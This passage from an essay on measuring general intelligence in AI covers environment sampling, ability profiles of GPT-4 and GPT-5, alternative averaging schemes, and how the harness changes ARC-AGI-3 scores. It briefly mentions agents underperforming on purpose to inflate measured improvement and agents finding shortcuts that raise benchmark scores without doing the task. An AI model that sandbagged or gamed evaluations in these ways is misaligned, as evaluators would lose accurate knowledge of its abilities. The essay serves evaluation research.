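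Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that their test was not general enough, because they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent. Legg and Veness suspected that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Rejecting a test because it fails to rank people first risks circularity, since researchers could keep changing the environments until they got the ranking they wanted. But there is independent evidence that the sample of environments was too narrow. People can learn chess, languages and plumbing, none of which Q-learning can learn with a table of values for a nine-cell board. The result shows that two agents can have nearly the same average score in a small class of environments even if they differ greatly in what they can learn outside it.

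One response is to sample richer environments. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) propose drawing games at random from a language for describing games. They also let the agent decide when to stop practising and start the scored part. A program that needs thousands of practice games and one that reasons without practice can then compete within the same total time. Scoring improvement directly would be less reliable, because an agent could play badly on purpose at the start.

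### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its measure on human abilities instead of random programs. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. The ten abilities it scores come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on different mental tests vary together. Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

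| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total is an equally weighted average of competence across the abilities. It measures learning mainly through long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience, and both models score 0 on this. The cap on each ability limits a specialised system's total, so one far better at mathematics than any person still earns only 10 points for mathematics. The definition excludes physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. The scores are for older models, so they do not show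 how the systems of late 2026 would do.

A battery like this works for people partly because their abilities tend to be correlated, so someone who does well on a few varied tests will probably do well on others. Machines' abilities need not be correlated in this way. GPT-5 scores full marks in mathematics and zero in storing new memories, which would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. Its results on the ten abilities are therefore weaker evidence than a person's would be about abilities the battery doesn't test.

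Equal weights are also hard to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% on speed earns 9 points even if it cannot retain anything new. A system could also total 90% while completely lacking one of the ten abilities. Equal weighting doesn't affect the requirement for AGI, because reaching 100% takes full marks in every ability, but it does affect the lower scores, which people use to judge progress.

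### Averages that penalise weak spots

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that make it progressively harder for strengths to offset weaknesses:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores for the separate abilities. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

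Applied to the four agents in the earlier table, with equal weights, these averages give a ranking that few people would dispute:

| Agent | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Lopsided agent | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Weak all-rounder | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Specialist | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The two stricter means rank the specialist last but still rank the lopsided agent above the weak all-rounder. They also avoid the main fault of entropy as a measure of breadth, which is that an agent can lower its score by improving at something.

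On Fourati's measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. His starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues' total. He supports the lower figures by comparing them with scores on other difficult tests. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard collection of language tasks. The comparison is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common scale.

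Scores of zero also cause difficulty, because a single one makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, but the choice of number affects the result and does not reflect anything the model can do. For Hendrycks and colleagues' profile of GPT-5, replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while using one thousandth gives about 31%.

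Fourati also simulates a model that matches GPT-5 except for a score of 30% in memory storage. The ordinary average rises by only 3 points, while the geometric mean, with the millionth floor, rises from about 15% to 54%. The larger increase makes sense if poor memory holds back everything else, but that is a claim about how the system works, and no choice of average can establish it. Hendrycks and colleagues publish the whole profile, which lets readers see the zero but doesn't settle how much it should count.

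### Levels and demands

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, separates depth, meaning performance on particular tasks, from breadth across tasks, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it. A general system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile. These levels work like the pass marks discussed earlier, with the marks set by comparison with people. An agent can't make up for failing most tasks by excelling at a few. But the result depends on whether "most" refers to the number of tasks or their total weight.

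*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks by what they demand. The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as reasoning and specialised knowledge, and used a language model to rate each question on every scale. Plotting a tested model's success against each demand gives a profile of its abilities. This extends the 2021 approach, which plotted success against a single scale of difficulty.

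The researchers applied the scales to 15 language models and 63 tasks, and used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. Their predictions were better than those of methods that worked directly from the question's text, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This evidence is valuable because calling an agent general usually means that it will cope with tasks it hasn't been tested on. The scales still depend on which demands the researchers thought of, and on a language model's judgement of how much each question requires.

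### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a test from ARC Prize, comes closer to measuring the ability to learn. It places agents in unfamiliar interactive games, in line with Chollet's view that intelligence lies in acquiring new skills efficiently. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%.

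*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 3 September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, manages what it can see of its earlier steps, and carries out its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every provider, while the Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text available to it at each step.

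If an agent is a complete rule from histories to actions, the agent is the model together with its harness. The two scores then don't contradict each other, because they belong to different agents that share a model. GPT-6 Astra therefore has no single true score. Its score depends on the harness, just as the number of digits a person can remember depends on whether they can write them down. For someone deciding whether to use the complete system, the relevant score is the one measured with the harness they will have.

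Comparing models is harder because a common harness may suit some models better than others. ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure, which is reasonable because it prevents developers from gaining an advantage through better surrounding software. Suppose one model scores 60% with the common harness and 90% with its own harness, while a rival scores 50% and 95%. The first model does better with the common harness, but the rival makes the better complete agent. Bennett's objection to rating software apart from its interpreter applies to any claim that one of these scores measures the model alone.

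What the harness contributes also matters. A general notebook that helps with any long task widens an agent's range, much as paper widens a person's. A harness containing hints about the test's games would instead supply part of the solution, which Chollet's measure would count as prior knowledge. Running the same harness on very different tasks would help distinguish the two, since a general aid should help with many of the tasks.

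The problem affects Hendrycks and colleagues' profile too. Reynolds notes that many models make up for poor memory storage with a very large context or by retrieving documents, and he regards this as faking persistence. However, if someone needs a system to remember last month's instructions, either method may be enough if it is reliable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the definition for not stating whether performance in response to prompts is sufficient. Without such a rule, two testers could both follow the definition and give the same model different scores.

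A shared harness makes results easier to compare across tests. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks with one harness. The leaderboard also analyses the agents' logs automatically, because agents often find shortcuts that raise their scores without doing the intended task.

### Human choices and targeted practice

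Nearly all these tests favour tasks that matter to people. Schaul and colleagues chose games partly because a wide community cares about them, Hendrycks and colleagues take the abilities they test from human psychology, and ARC-AGI-3 uses games that people can solve. This is sensible for finding out whether machines can do what people do, but less suitable for deciding whether people or machines are more general, because the tests are unlikely to include tasks that people can't do at all.

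Tests built on random programs avoid this bias but have others. AIQ gives much of its weight to very short BF programs, and the boards in the experiment with people were so simple that a table of values was enough to handle them. Neither kind of sample is neutral, so a claim that an agent is general is stronger if it holds on both.

Practice on the kind of task a test uses can raise an agent's score without much widening the range of tasks it can do. Insa-Cabrera complained in 2011 that designers adjust their algorithms to the tasks used for evaluation, so better results may only mean that the designers understand those tasks better. His own experiments needed similar adjustments, as did the AIQ tests, for which Legg and Veness searched for each agent's best settings. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also mention a relatively simple program from 2003 that scored well on IQ tests but had nothing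 like the general abilities those scores indicate in people.

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months may have happened because models became much better at learning unfamiliar tasks, because developers trained them on similar games, or both. Keeping the test games secret stops a model from memorising their solutions, but doesn't stop a developer from building thousands of games in the same style. A stronger check would compare the gain on the games with the gain on a kind of task that the developers did not expect.
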